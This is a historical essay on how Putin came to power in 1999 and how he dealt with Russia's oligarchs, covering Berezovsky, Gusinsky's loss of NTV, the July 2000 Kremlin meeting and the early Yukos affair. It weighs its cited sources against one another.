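Primakov soon became a danger to Berezovsky and to Yeltsin's relatives. In January 1999 the prosecutor general, Yuri Skuratov, opened a case against Berezovsky over Aeroflot's money. Primakov announced an amnesty for thousands of prisoners and remarked that it would free cells for people guilty of economic crimes. Skuratov was also secretly investigating Mabetex with Swiss prosecutors, who suspected the Swiss construction company of bribing officials to win contracts to renovate the Kremlin. A Swiss prosecutor told him that the head of Mabetex had paid the bills on credit cards belonging to Yeltsin and his two daughters.

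The Kremlin tried to force Skuratov out with a video of two prostitutes in bed with a man who looked like him. When he refused to go, state television broadcast the video. On 6 April Skuratov's office issued a warrant for Berezovsky's arrest, which prosecutors withdrew within about a week. On 12 May Yeltsin dismissed Primakov, who had the approval of two thirds of voters.

Members of Yeltsin's circle had once sent Berezovsky to offer Yeltsin's support for the presidency to Yuri Luzhkov, the popular mayor of Moscow, if he would grant them immunity and leave the results of privatisation alone. According to the journalist Mikhail Zygar, whom *The Kremlin's Noose* cites, Luzhkov refused because he thought the Family was finished. He formed a bloc called Fatherland-All Russia with regional governors, and Primakov joined it on 17 August. Luzhkov also talked about reallocating shares in some privatised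 companies. If the bloc won, Yeltsin's relatives might face prosecution and the oligarchs might lose their companies.

### Who chose Putin?

Vladimir Putin was a former KGB lieutenant colonel who had worked for Anatoly Sobchak, the mayor of St Petersburg, before joining the Kremlin staff in 1996. In July 1998 Yeltsin made him head of the FSB, the domestic security service. On 9 August 1999 Yeltsin dismissed Sergei Stepashin, who had been prime minister for less than three months, and appointed Putin in his place. Yeltsin said on television that day that he wanted Putin to succeed him as president.

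Berezovsky later claimed to have arranged this. In his account, which Goldfarb published, he and Putin met in April 1999 by a disused lift shaft behind Putin's office and agreed that Primakov had to go. Berezovsky asked whether Putin would consider becoming Yeltsin's heir, and Putin answered that he would rather be Berezovsky. In mid-July Berezovsky flew to Biarritz, where Putin was on holiday, and told him that Yeltsin wanted him as prime minister. Putin said he wasn't sure he was ready and asked to run Gazprom instead, but eventually agreed to accept if Yeltsin asked him in person.

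Yumashev agrees that Berezovsky went to Biarritz, but says that nobody sent him. In his account, Berezovsky heard that Alexander Voloshin, who had become Yeltsin's chief of staff that March, was discussing Putin as a possible prime minister, and rushed to France to be first with the news. This would have been in character, since in March 1997 Berezovsky had flown to Nizhny Novgorod to tell Nemtsov that he, Berezovsky, had decided to bring him into the government. Dyachenko, whom Yeltsin had sent with the real offer, arrived after a seven-hour drive and was furious to find that Berezovsky had got there first.

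Other details count against Berezovsky. In May 1999 he and Abramovich wanted the railways minister, Nikolai Aksenenko, to replace Primakov, but Chubais went to see Yeltsin at the last minute and got the job for Stepashin. And if Berezovsky really offered the succession to Luzhkov, Putin can't have been his plan from the beginning.

Yeltsin and his aides don't quite agree either. Yeltsin wrote that he had already settled on Putin when he appointed Stepashin as a stopgap. Yumashev says Stepashin was a serious candidate until he seemed unable to handle Chechnya and the coming Duma election. Yumashev's version fits the events of early August better. Yeltsin tentatively offered Putin the job on 5 August, but Voloshin persuaded him to wait over the weekend. On 6 August Yumashev, Dyachenko, Voloshin and Chubais argued about the appointment for hours. Chubais thought Stepashin had a better chance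 of winning an election, and he had some reason to, since Stepashin's approval rating had reached 42 percent. On 8 August Chubais gathered a group of oligarchs to oppose the appointment and asked Aven to talk Putin out of accepting. Putin arrived forty minutes late and got out of his car shouting that he had already agreed.

Belton (2024), in *Putin and the Oligarchs*, puts much more weight on the security services. She describes a network of KGB men who stayed in the background under Yeltsin and took over the economy after Putin's rise, and argues that the people who installed Putin underestimated this network. Her main witness is Sergei Pugachev, once known as the Kremlin's banker, who told her that he had manoeuvred to bring Putin to power and had ignored a warning about appointing someone from the KGB. By the time he spoke to her, the state and Putin's allies had taken his businesses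 and he had fled Russia, so he had good reason to make Putin's circle look sinister, and perhaps to exaggerate his own part. Even so, he describes a banker promoting a KGB man, not the KGB choosing a president. The journalist Yulia Latynina also argues that the Family, not the FSB, brought Putin forward.

Belton's emphasis better explains why the Family wanted someone like Putin. Yeltsin's last three prime ministers had each led a security or intelligence service. Yumashev had also recommended a KGB veteran as chief of staff in December 1998, on the grounds that the president's office "needed some force behind it". Yeltsin was losing his hold on parliament and the prosecutors, and he was turning to people who could frighten them.

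The evidence suggests that Yeltsin chose Putin, on the advice of Voloshin, Yumashev and Dyachenko. Berezovsky had supported Putin for the FSB job, carried messages and lobbied. *The Kremlin's Power Play* (2016), a chapter by the political scientist Lilia Shevtsova, counts him among those who orchestrated Putin's ascent. That fairly describes what he did after August, but the oligarchs as a group did not pick Putin, and some met to stop him.

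### Unity, ORT and the money

In August 1999, about 1 percent of Russians told pollsters they would vote for Putin as president. He had no party, and the Duma election was four months away.

In September, while in hospital with hepatitis, Berezovsky worked out a plan for a new party. At Voloshin's country house he told Yeltsin's team that a president needed a party and that Yeltsin had been wrong to do without one. Voloshin resisted, then lent his first deputy to the project. Berezovsky and his men toured the provinces, warning governors that Primakov would bring back central planning and abolish their elections. On 22 September thirty-nine governors founded Unity. The organisers chose Sergei Shoigu, the minister for emergencies, as its leader because they wanted to see how the party did before attaching Putin to it. The political scientist Henry Hale describes Unity as a decoy, meant to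 take enough votes from Fatherland-All Russia to spoil Primakov's chances in the presidential election.

Berezovsky and Abramovich provided most of the money, according to *The Kremlin's Noose*. Zygar puts the total at about $170 million and the average contribution from an oligarch at $10 million, which would mean roughly seventeen donors. Nobody has published accounts that would confirm either number. If both figures are about right, many tycoons who had no part in choosing Putin helped fund his party.

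The most visible help came from ORT, whose Sunday evening programme, presented by Sergei Dorenko, attacked Luzhkov every week from early September. Some of the charges were plausible, such as corruption in the Moscow city government. Others were not, such as those linking Luzhkov to the murder of an American businessman and to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Dorenko also attacked Primakov with hints of bad health and a false story about a plot to kill the president of Georgia. Berezovsky denied controlling the programme, but the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* published a bugged telephone call in which he told Dorenko how to present the murder case and reminded him to keep Putin out of it.

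Dorenko's show overtook *Itogi*, NTV's rival news programme, in the ratings, and polls found that viewers trusted him more than *Itogi*'s presenters. According to the analyst Laura Belin, ORT and the state-owned RTR also covered the new war in Chechnya in a way that encouraged viewers to credit Putin for it.

In mid-November Unity was still polling at only 7 percent and Fatherland-All Russia at 20, although Dorenko had been on air for more than two months. By then 74 percent of Russians approved of Putin's government. On 24 November Putin said that, as an ordinary citizen, he would vote for Unity. On 19 December Unity won 23.3 percent, just behind the Communists with 24.3, while Fatherland-All Russia fell to 13.3. The timing suggests that Putin's popularity lifted Unity far more than Unity lifted Putin. Berezovsky contributed a party ready for Putin to endorse and a channel that had spent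 the autumn damaging Fatherland-All Russia.

### Gusinsky on the other side

Gusinsky backed Luzhkov and Primakov. In May 1999 *Itogi* showed viewers a chart of the Family and suggested that its members were hiding money abroad. Yeltsin said he felt stabbed in the back by people he had thought of as allies. The Kremlin got a state bank to back out of a loan agreement with Gusinsky's company, Media-Most, and then declared the company insolvent. Berezovsky, who had sat up all night with Gusinsky during the crisis of June 1996, accused him in an interview of "political racketeering".

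Most tycoons neither helped Putin to power nor trusted him. Russian Life's *The Oligarchs and the President* (2004) says that some waited to see who would win, expecting to come to terms with any new president or bribe their way out of trouble. Yumashev remembered businesses queuing in August to offer Primakov and Luzhkov money. Some of the donors to Unity that autumn were probably hedging in the same way.

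NTV's opposition makes it possible to measure how much a television channel affected votes in this election. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared votes in areas with and without access to NTV, the only national channel independent of the government, which reached about three quarters of the population. Once they had accounted for measurable differences between areas, access to the signal was close to random, so they could treat the remaining difference in votes as the channel's effect.

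Where people could watch NTV, the vote for the government's party was 8.9 percentage points lower, the combined vote for the main opposition parties was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. In survey data, people who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had the same voting intentions a month earlier.

These are large effects for a party that won 23.3 percent. If NTV reduced Unity's vote by 8.9 points in the areas that held three quarters of the population, it lowered the party's national vote by between six and seven points. Without NTV, Unity would probably have come first. The same method can't measure ORT's effect, because almost every town received ORT. A lone critical channel may also have a larger effect than an additional friendly one. But the study makes it much easier to believe that Dorenko changed votes. It also shows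 how much a president could gain by silencing NTV, or lose if the owner of ORT turned against him.

### Why they expected a manageable president

Yeltsin's circle had seen Putin take risks for his former boss, Sobchak. In the autumn of 1997 prosecutors were close to arresting Sobchak for corruption. On 7 November, a public holiday, Putin had FSB officers under a friend's command take Sobchak by ambulance from a hospital to the airport, where a chartered jet flew him to Paris. Yumashev had warned that he would have to dismiss Putin if the plan failed. Yeltsin disliked Sobchak, but wrote that he felt respect and gratitude when he learned what Putin had done.

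Putin had also helped to protect the Family. He visited Skuratov twice to urge him to resign, and on the second visit he hinted that Skuratov might be investigated. On 2 April 1999 he appeared on television with Stepashin to declare that the man in the video was Skuratov.

Knight points out that Putin was also protecting himself in both cases. Sobchak knew about Putin's dealings in St Petersburg, and Sobchak's wife had given Putin the impression that her husband might talk if arrested. Skuratov had been investigating Sobchak and might have investigated Putin next. In 1997 and 1999 Putin and his patrons had the same enemies, so they could learn little from his help about how he would behave once he was president and no longer needed them.

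Berezovsky also thought that Putin was too junior to be independent. When Yumashev asked him in June 1998 about making Putin head of the FSB, he liked the idea of putting a lieutenant colonel above generals. He reasoned that the generals would snub Putin, which would make Putin more loyal to the Kremlin. As director, Putin removed about two thousand senior staff and brought in former colleagues from the Leningrad KGB, including Nikolai Patrushev, who succeeded him. Within a year he had his own following in the most powerful agency in the country. Berezovsky and the Family then made much the same bet when they backed him for president, since he had no party and almost no public profile.

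Putin's manner helped him win trust. When he sent Nemtsov evidence of corruption around Chubais, he added only that he was reporting it "at your discretion". Nemtsov asked what that meant, and Putin replied that Nemtsov was the boss. In February 1999, when Primakov's government was pursuing Berezovsky and many officials were avoiding him, Putin came uninvited to a birthday party for Berezovsky's partner and said he didn't care what Primakov thought. Shortly before the presidential election, Berezovsky told an interviewer that Putin had never struggled for power and had only accepted Yeltsin's proposal.

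Some signs suggested that Putin was less pliable than this. In November 1998 Berezovsky published an open letter to him saying that FSB officers had received an order to kill Berezovsky. Putin replied that Berezovsky would face charges if the story was false, and dismissed the officers who had spoken out. In September 1999 Berezovsky had just advised against a full war in Chechnya when Putin told him to stop all contact with Chechen politicians, with whom he had long dealt. By Berezovsky's account, Putin said that if he believed even 1 percent of what his people told him about Berezovsky, the two of them wouldn't be talking.

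Yeltsin's circle may not have trusted Putin, but they had run short of candidates. Luzhkov had refused their terms, Primakov was an enemy, and Stepashin had tried to mediate when they wanted someone to fight. Nemtsov thought they didn't care how the next president governed as long as he protected them. Putin kept his word to protect them, and his first decision as acting president was to grant Yeltsin immunity.

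### What Putin had without them

In early August 1999 Chechen militants invaded the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan. Yeltsin gave Putin full authority over military operations, and the militants withdrew within about two weeks. In September four bombs destroyed or damaged apartment buildings in Dagestan, Moscow and Volgodonsk, killing about 300 people. Putin blamed Chechens, and by October nearly 100,000 troops had entered Chechnya.

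Who planned the bombings is still disputed. On 22 September, residents of Ryazan found sacks and a detonator in the basement of their building, and local experts identified an explosive. The men who planted them turned out to be FSB agents. Patrushev then said the sacks contained sugar and had been part of a training exercise. The Hudson Institute's *How Putin Became President* argues that the available evidence points to the Kremlin and the FSB. No independent investigation has settled the matter, and the Duma voted against holding one. Most Russians at the time accepted the official account. In a poll published on 28 September, 64 percent favoured massive bombing of Chechnya if there were further attacks.

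Putin's approval rating reached 80 percent that autumn. In August, 1 percent would have voted for him, though approval and voting intention aren't directly comparable. No candidate in 1996 had been nearly as popular. ORT helped to spread his popularity and could perhaps have damaged it. But his popularity rested mainly on a war that he commanded, and it had grown despite NTV's hostility to Unity.

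Putin also needed the tycoons' money less each month. The price of oil rose from about $10 a barrel at the beginning of 1999 to about $25 by the end. Oil exporters earned more, which the state could tax, and the cheaper rouble helped Russian factories compete with imports. Yeltsin had needed bankers to find cash for a bankrupt government in 1996, but Putin was about to lead a government whose income was rising and which could use the police and the FSB to collect what companies owed it.

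Yeltsin resigned on 31 December 1999, which made Putin acting president and brought the election forward from June to 26 March. The earlier date helped Putin because his opponents had already spent their money on the Duma campaign and there was less time for the war in Chechnya to go wrong. Primakov decided not to run.

Berezovsky spent much of that winter abroad. His partner, Yelena Gorbunova, said that soon after the Duma election Abramovich had brought him an ultimatum from Yumashev, Dyachenko and Voloshin to leave the country, because his reputation would hurt Putin's campaign. She said that he took no offence, since he wanted Putin to win, and that he told them to use ORT without him. Putin won in the first round with 53 percent of the vote.

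## How did Putin remove Gusinsky and Berezovsky, and what did he offer the rest?

Before the March 2000 presidential election, Putin promised to keep an equal distance from all the oligarchs and said that they would "cease to exist as a class". William Tompson, in *Putin and the 'Oligarchs'* (2005), thinks Putin almost certainly meant to echo Stalin, who had used similar words about the richer peasants. Putin then drove Gusinsky and Berezovsky out of the country and let most of the others keep their companies.

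### Gusinsky loses NTV

The criminal case against Gusinsky began before Putin became president. On 2 November 1999, about seven weeks before the Duma election in which NTV opposed the Kremlin's party, an investigator from the prosecutor general's office interviewed him as a witness. The same investigator opened a case against him on 15 March 2000, eleven days before the presidential election. The prosecutors alleged that in 1996 and 1997 Gusinsky and an executive of Russian Video, a state company, had moved a television channel worth $10 million into a private firm without paying the state for it. These facts are in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004).

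Gusinsky's holding company, Media-Most, was also in dispute with state-controlled Gazprom over money Media-Most owed it. After Gazprom broke off talks about the debt, officers from the prosecutor's office and the FSB searched Media-Most's Moscow offices on 11 May, four days after Putin's inauguration. They were officially investigating whether the company's security staff had invaded people's privacy.

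In June the prosecutors summoned Gusinsky, who was abroad, as a witness in another case. When he returned on 13 June, they arrested him and held him in Butyrka prison for three days. An amnesty the Duma had passed in May required prosecutors to end proceedings against anyone who held a Soviet or Russian order or medal. Gusinsky held the Friendship of the Peoples Order, so they should have dropped the case. The government later said that the investigator learned of the award only on the day of Gusinsky's release, but the investigator had recorded it himself at the November interview. Two weeks after the arrest, an amendment removed the alleged offence from the amnesty.

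While Gusinsky was in prison, Mikhail Lesin, the acting press minister, offered to drop the charges if he sold Media-Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom chose. The investigator released Gusinsky on 16 June but barred him from leaving the country, and he signed the contract on 20 July. An annex, which Lesin also signed, made the sale depend on the end of the criminal case and on guarantees that Gusinsky and his colleagues could travel freely. It also required the company's owners and executives to refrain from public statements that would discredit the institutions of the state.

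Six days later the investigator closed the case, citing Gusinsky's "sincere repentance" and his voluntary transfer of Media-Most shares to a company under state control. Gusinsky left Russia the same day. Media-Most then refused to complete the sale, saying he had agreed to it under duress.

Gazprom had guaranteed some of Media-Most's loans, and on 19 September it asked the prosecutors to find out how the company had spent the money. Eight days later the same investigator opened a fraud case about the loans. Spanish police arrested Gusinsky on a Russian warrant in December, and he spent more than three months under house arrest at his villa, on bail of $5.5 million. A Moscow district court ruled that the new case was unlawful because the investigators had too little evidence of fraud. A higher court reversed this ten days later, holding that nobody could appeal against a decision to open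 a criminal case. On 4 April 2001 the Spanish judges refused to extradite him. Among other things, they found it peculiar that a contract for the sale of shares should have such an annex.

By then Gusinsky had lost NTV. Gazprom, a large shareholder in the channel and a creditor of its parent company, held a shareholders' meeting on 3 April that replaced the board. Alfred Kokh, who headed Gazprom's media subsidiary, was the former privatisation minister whom Gusinsky's outlets had attacked over the Svyazinvest sale in 1997. Early on 14 April the new managers and their guards took over NTV's studios, and many of its journalists left. Gusinsky's newspaper *Segodnya* closed within days.

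### What the Strasbourg judges found

The European judges ruled unanimously for Gusinsky in May 2004, but they didn't accept that the prosecutors had invented the case. They thought the evidence about Russian Video could persuade an objective observer that he might have committed the offence. His detention was still unlawful because the amnesty covered him, and because Russian law allowed detention before charge only in "exceptional circumstances" without defining them.

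The judges also found a breach of Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes the convention does not allow. The Russian government did not dispute that a minister had signed the annex, that the annex linked the criminal case to the sale, or that the investigator had closed the case partly because Gusinsky had handed over his shares. The judges held that criminal proceedings and detention must not become "part of commercial bargaining strategies", and that the facts strongly suggested an attempt to intimidate Gusinsky.

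The court found only that Gusinsky's detention had served "other reasons" besides the criminal inquiry. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, went further than the judgment when it reported that the court had found the investigation "politically motivated" (CPJ's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case* (2004)). Gusinsky himself argued that the authorities wanted to silence his media, and the annex supports him, since a creditor who only wanted his money back would not need a promise to stop discrediting state institutions.

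Gusinsky may well have disliked the terms of the agreement, but he signed it while he faced charges that carried five to ten years in prison and could not leave the country. After the ruling, the Moscow Times column *Gusinsky Ruling Leads to a Slippery Slope* nonetheless described the agreement as a buyout that he abandoned because the terms didn't suit him. The court awarded him €88,000 for legal costs, but he did not get NTV back.

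### Berezovsky turns against Putin

In the autumn of 1999 Berezovsky recruited governors to the pro-Putin party, Unity, by warning them that Primakov would abolish their elections. In May 2000 Putin proposed to remove the governors from the upper house of parliament, where they sat by right, and replace them with appointed senators. Berezovsky attacked Putin's approach in an open letter at the end of May. In mid-July he gave up his seat in the Duma, and with it his immunity from prosecution, to start what he called a "constructive opposition".

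The break was not yet complete. Jensen (2000) reported for RFE/RL in late July that Berezovsky had recently put his daughter on ORT's board and that a state bank might lend him $85 million to run the channel. A day later Berezovsky told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that Putin was still a liberal and that most of the other oligarchs were "as timid as rabbits", according to RFE/RL's *Newsline* (2000).

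On 12 August the submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea, and all 118 men aboard died. Putin stayed on holiday by the Black Sea for several days. Berezovsky used ORT, the channel that had helped to elect Putin, to criticise how he had handled the disaster.

The response came quickly, as the chronology in Gloster's judgment shows. In early September Berezovsky published another open letter to Putin, saying that he had received an ultimatum to hand over his ORT shares or follow Gusinsky. He proposed putting the shares in a trust that journalists would manage. About a week later Putin said that Berezovsky was changing from a witness into a suspect in the Aeroflot case. In October Putin told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that the state held "a big club" and would use it only once, to deliver a crushing blow to the head. On 30 October a prosecutor announced on television that he would bring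 new charges over Aeroflot. Berezovsky fled to France and never returned to Russia.

Berezovsky may have been guilty in the Aeroflot case, but guilt can't explain its timing, which had followed his political fortunes from the start. Prosecutors opened the case in January 1999, when Primakov was prime minister and Berezovsky was his enemy. They closed the case against Berezovsky on 4 November 1999, during the campaign in which his party and channel were helping Putin. They revived it within weeks of the *Kursk* broadcasts.

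Tompson writes that Putin punished Gusinsky for opposing him and Berezovsky for having helped him. He argues that Putin did not want to seem indebted to someone as unpopular as Berezovsky. Putin's circle had indeed asked Berezovsky to stay out of sight during the election campaign. But prosecutors threatened him with charges only after he had criticised the regional reforms, left the Duma and broadcast the *Kursk* reports. The timing suggests that he was punished for this opposition rather than for his earlier help, which did not protect him.

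Lesin, who had signed Gusinsky's annex, negotiated in October with Berezovsky's partner, Patarkatsishvili, over the ORT shares. Those talks failed, and Abramovich bought the shares and left the channel to the state. On 7 December prosecutors arrested Nikolai Glushkov, a close friend of Berezovsky who had profited with him from the Aeroflot arrangement. Berezovsky said that Abramovich visited him on the French Riviera soon afterwards and used the arrest to make him sell, but Gloster concluded that no such meeting took place.

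Berezovsky applied for asylum in Britain in October 2001 and received it in September 2003. In 2007 a Moscow court convicted him in his absence of embezzling from Aeroflot, a charge he denied.

### Berezovsky in the London court

Berezovsky's lawsuit against Abramovich came to trial in October 2011. According to The Moscow Times' *Abramovich Beats 'Dishonest' Berezovsky in Court*, Berezovsky accused Abramovich of using the threat of Kremlin retribution to make him sell his stakes in Sibneft and the aluminium company RusAl. He sought $5.6 billion. The case depended on which man the judge believed, because the agreements Berezovsky relied on were oral, the events were more than a decade old, and Patarkatsishvili, who might have confirmed his story, had died in 2008.

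She believed Abramovich. In a passage that the legal writer Mark Solon quotes, she called Berezovsky an inherently unreliable witness who "regarded truth as a transitory, flexible concept". He also had a very high opinion of his own importance. When his opponents' lawyer listed three reasons for his influence under Yeltsin, he said the lawyer had left out the main one: "it's my intellectual capacity". He said he knew more than his own side's expert on Russian history, "because I made the history". Both traits are reasons to doubt his story that he picked Putin as Yeltsin's heir.

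Berezovsky's account of the September ultimatum is more believable than most of what he said. He made it public in 2000, years before he had a lawsuit to win, and six weeks earlier the press minister had signed a similar deal with Gusinsky. The judgment doesn't settle whether officials threatened Berezovsky. Gloster found that Abramovich had not, but she thought it unnecessary, with few exceptions, to make findings about political events.

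The ruling surprised many Russian businessmen, who had assumed that Berezovsky was a part-owner of Sibneft. *You Shouldn't Lie, Mr. Berezovsky*, a 2012 column in The Moscow Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that Abramovich had at first been willing to admit Berezovsky's part-ownership and say that he had bought him out. This is hearsay, and Gloster, who heard both men under oath, found that Abramovich had been paying for protection, or *krysha*.

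Her account of this protection helps to explain how Berezovsky's position collapsed. She found that nobody could build a large business in Russia in the 1990s without both political protection and protection from violence. Berezovsky said he went into politics in 1994 after gangs working for his rivals attacked his car showrooms and someone tried to kill him. Abramovich, who relied on Berezovsky for political protection and on Patarkatsishvili for physical protection, testified that a client could not simply end such a relationship. The client might owe his company's existence to his patron, but no court could enforce the debt, because the patron was selling political favours or the threat of force.

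Berezovsky's income from Abramovich therefore depended on his standing in the Kremlin, which he lost in 2000. Abramovich still felt he owed Berezovsky a final payment. Berezovsky later sued for more, asking an English court to treat a relationship based on influence as if it had been a partnership in a company.

Berezovsky was found dead at his home near Ascot, west of London, on 23 March 2013, less than seven months after the judgment. Police found no sign of a struggle. Experts disagreed about whether he had hanged himself, and the coroner recorded an open verdict.

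### The attacks of July 2000

While Gusinsky was negotiating for his freedom, prosecutors and tax police moved against the other large companies. *The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs' Diapers … for Which They Thank the President*, by the journalist Elena Dikun, lists four such moves in four days.

- On 10 July a deputy prosecutor general wrote to Potanin that his bank had underpaid by $140 million for its 38 percent of Norilsk Nickel. If he paid, there would be no legal action.
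- On 11 July the tax police announced a criminal case against the managers of LUKoil for evading tax on about $500 million.
- On 12 July investigators opened a tax case against the heads of AvtoVAZ, the carmaker with which Berezovsky had long done business.
- On 13 July the state auditors sent prosecutors their doubts about the privatisation of the electricity monopoly, which Chubais now ran.

The demand to Potanin was far larger than the discount he had received by Treisman's figures, at either 1995 or 1996 prices.

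Putin then stepped in as protector in one case after another, in what Tompson calls a "catch-and-release" campaign. Gusinsky had left prison in June after Putin criticised his detention. Putin met Potanin, and federal prosecutors took over the Norilsk case and settled it out of court. Vagit Alekperov, the head of LUKoil, met Putin privately, which ended rumours of his arrest. Each man learned that he was vulnerable and that Putin could give or withdraw protection.

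The tycoons could expect little public sympathy. In a poll published that month, 75 percent of Russians favoured prosecuting people who had privatised state companies illegally, and 63 percent wanted the state to undo illegal privatisations. But Putin had reasons to hold back. Tompson thinks an attack on all the tycoons at once would have reduced tax revenue and sent money abroad just as the economy was recovering. The economy minister, German Gref, called reversing the privatisations "the biggest bomb that would blow us all up", according to Lambroschini (2000).

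### Who came to the Kremlin, and what Putin said

Boris Nemtsov, who by then led a liberal party in the Duma, proposed that Putin and the businessmen meet and sign an agreement. His draft put most of the obligations on the government, which would decide on loans, licences and privileges openly and according to the law. According to Jensen, Nemtsov also expected the businessmen to ask for an end to investigations of past privatisations. In return they would promise to follow the rules. The Kremlin agreed to the meeting but refused to sign anything.

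The meeting took place on 28 July and lasted 160 minutes. Most reports say that 21 businessmen attended, though Jensen's preview mentioned 18 invitations. The guests included Potanin, Alekperov, Khodorkovsky and Rem Vyakhirev, the head of Gazprom, and some much less powerful figures, such as the head of a St Petersburg brewery. Chubais was away meeting the president of Finland.

Putin's deputy chief of staff, Vladislav Surkov, had drawn up the guest list. According to Dikun, the Kremlin removed Gusinsky and Berezovsky from Nemtsov's version as "overly politicized" and removed Abramovich without explanation. But Lambroschini heard that Abramovich had declined an invitation. Abramovich's critics told Dikun that he didn't need a group meeting because he could settle his problems privately with the heads of Putin's staff.

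The official account covered only Putin's opening remarks. He told his guests that they had built this state themselves, largely through political structures they controlled, so there was no point in "blaming the reflection in the mirror". RFE/RL's *Newsline*, citing Russian agencies, reported that he also promised to oppose overturning past privatisations and invited proposals for a time limit on prosecuting old offences. The two sides agreed to hold regular consultations.

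According to Dikun, Putin qualified the promise about property by saying that the courts could still hear challenges to particular privatisations and that investigators would pursue any violations they found. His prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, had said much the same on 1 July. Because so many of the deals had broken some rule, the Kremlin could apply the exception to almost any company it chose.

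### Was there a bargain?

Most later accounts say that Putin offered to leave the oligarchs' property alone if they stayed out of politics. He made the promise about property in public, with an exception for violations of the law. But nobody has produced a record of him asking them to stay out of politics, and people close to the events described his terms differently.

After the meeting, Nemtsov announced the end of the oligarchs. Aris (2000), in *Power*, reports that he told reporters, "They want to be law-abiding taxpayers." The economist Mikhail Delyagin told Lambroschini that the Kremlin would demand tax money and "unconditional agreement to all of the state's actions", which is much more than staying out of politics. The version closest to the familiar one came from Vyacheslav Nikonov, the head of a Moscow think tank, after Khodorkovsky's arrest in 2003. His summary of Putin's message,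 in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Government Will Not Take Over Economy, Putin Says*, was that politics was for Putin, the tycoons should at least pretend to pay their taxes, and all of them were under investigation.

Tompson admits that he too once believed Putin had reached a lasting settlement in 2000. He later came to see the July bargain as close to a "foundational political myth". Nobody wrote it down, and reports from the time don't make clear what either side promised, but journalists, investors and the oligarchs believed in it. In 2004 a government official told Tompson that the real understanding had come from private meetings between Putin and individual businessmen in the summer of 2000. If so, the tycoons may not all have heard the same terms, and they could not have known whether Putin was keeping his word to the others.

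Dikun doubted that the meeting mattered much. She pointed out that Yeltsin had held two similar meetings in 1997, with the same stock phrases about business and government not being enemies. Few of the guests supported Nemtsov's plan for open dealings, and most seemed content to hear that they would not all be sent to prison. But she also noted that the authorities soon closed the criminal cases without explanation. That may have mattered more to the businessmen than anything Putin said at the meeting, though the same officials could reopen the cases.

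Putin made the tycoons' access to him more formal. He met 21 businessmen again on 24 January 2001 (Abbas 2001, *The Head of State Meets the Oligarchs…*), and later held quarterly meetings with the leaders of the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, which became known as the oligarchs' trade union. For most of the tycoons, these meetings replaced the kind of personal access that Berezovsky had enjoyed under Yeltsin.

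The remaining oligarchs were not all equally distant from Putin. A year after the election, Aris wrote in *Privatization all over again* that a company's success no longer depended on how close it was to the Kremlin. OSW (2002), a Warsaw research centre, disagreed and named Abramovich as the symbol of the new privilege. Jensen had noticed this privilege in 2000, when he thought the charges against LUKoil might be meant partly to keep it out of the sale of a state oil company that Abramovich's Sibneft was considering buying. Abramovich was not completely exempt, since Abbas counts Sibneft among the companies under investigation that summer, but he kept his company and his access, and he acquired Berezovsky's shares in ORT.

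### Why the other tycoons did not resist

The day after Gusinsky's arrest, other leading businessmen sent Putin a letter on his behalf. Tompson calls this intervention half-hearted, and the businessmen did little more for Gusinsky or, later, for Berezovsky. They did not think they would be next. Most of them used politics to protect their businesses, while Gusinsky and Berezovsky often seemed to run their businesses to gain political influence. The Norilsk case frightened the others far more, because they too had bought state companies on questionable terms.

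The order of events also helped Putin. In July he let the authorities threaten many tycoons at once. But by the time prosecutors threatened Berezovsky with new charges in the autumn, the others had been reassured about privatisation and the cases against them had been closed. Defending him would have put that reassurance at risk and exposed them to prosecution again.

Gusinsky and Berezovsky both lost their channels without having been convicted of anything. An open case was enough to keep Gusinsky in Russia until he signed, and the threat of one made Berezovsky leave. Gazprom's debt claims also let the Kremlin present the takeover of NTV as an ordinary dispute between a company and its creditor. ORT was similarly vulnerable because its private owners had to cover its running costs, and in 2000 Berezovsky was hoping to borrow the money from a state bank.

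Putin also began with the two men who could do him the most harm. Gusinsky's NTV had cost Putin's party votes in the 1999 election, and the *Kursk* coverage had shown that Berezovsky's ORT could be used against him as well. By mid-April 2001 the state controlled both channels. Many of NTV's journalists moved to TV-6, a smaller channel in which Berezovsky held a majority stake. A minority shareholder, a pension fund linked to LUKoil, went to court to have TV-6 liquidated, and the channel went off the air in January 2002.

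In June 1996, Gusinsky and Berezovsky used the television channels NTV and ORT to publicize the arrest of two campaign aides within hours. When prosecutors had Khodorkovsky arrested in 2003, no oligarch had a national channel to do the same.

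## Why was Khodorkovsky jailed and Yukos broken up?

Khodorkovsky was among the businessmen at the Kremlin in July 2000 when Putin promised to oppose reversing past privatisations. Three years later he was the richest man in Russia. His oil company, Yukos, employed about 100,000 people and had six main refineries. In April 2003 it agreed to merge with Abramovich's Sibneft, which would have created one of the world's largest private oil producers. By the end of 2007 Khodorkovsky was in prison in eastern Siberia and Yukos no longer existed.

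### Khodorkovsky in 2003

Yukos had treated its minority shareholders badly in the late 1990s, but from about 2000 Khodorkovsky tried to run it like a Western company. Yukos published accounts to international standards, appointed foreign directors and in 2002 disclosed who owned it. Khodorkovsky also set up a charity, Open Russia, and put Henry Kissinger on its board.

Khodorkovsky was openly funding two liberal parties, Yabloko and the Union of Right Forces, for the Duma election due in December 2003. Other Yukos shareholders supported the Communists, who put men from the company on their list of candidates. Vladimir Dubov, one of the company's main owners, already sat in the Duma and chaired its tax subcommittee. Yukos lobbyists had helped block or weaken bills to raise taxes on oil.

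In May 2003 a Moscow think tank claimed that a group of oligarchs led by Khodorkovsky planned to turn Russia into a parliamentary republic, with him as prime minister. Its evidence was thin. But Khodorkovsky had said he would leave business at 45, and he would turn 45 in 2008, when Putin's second term was due to end.

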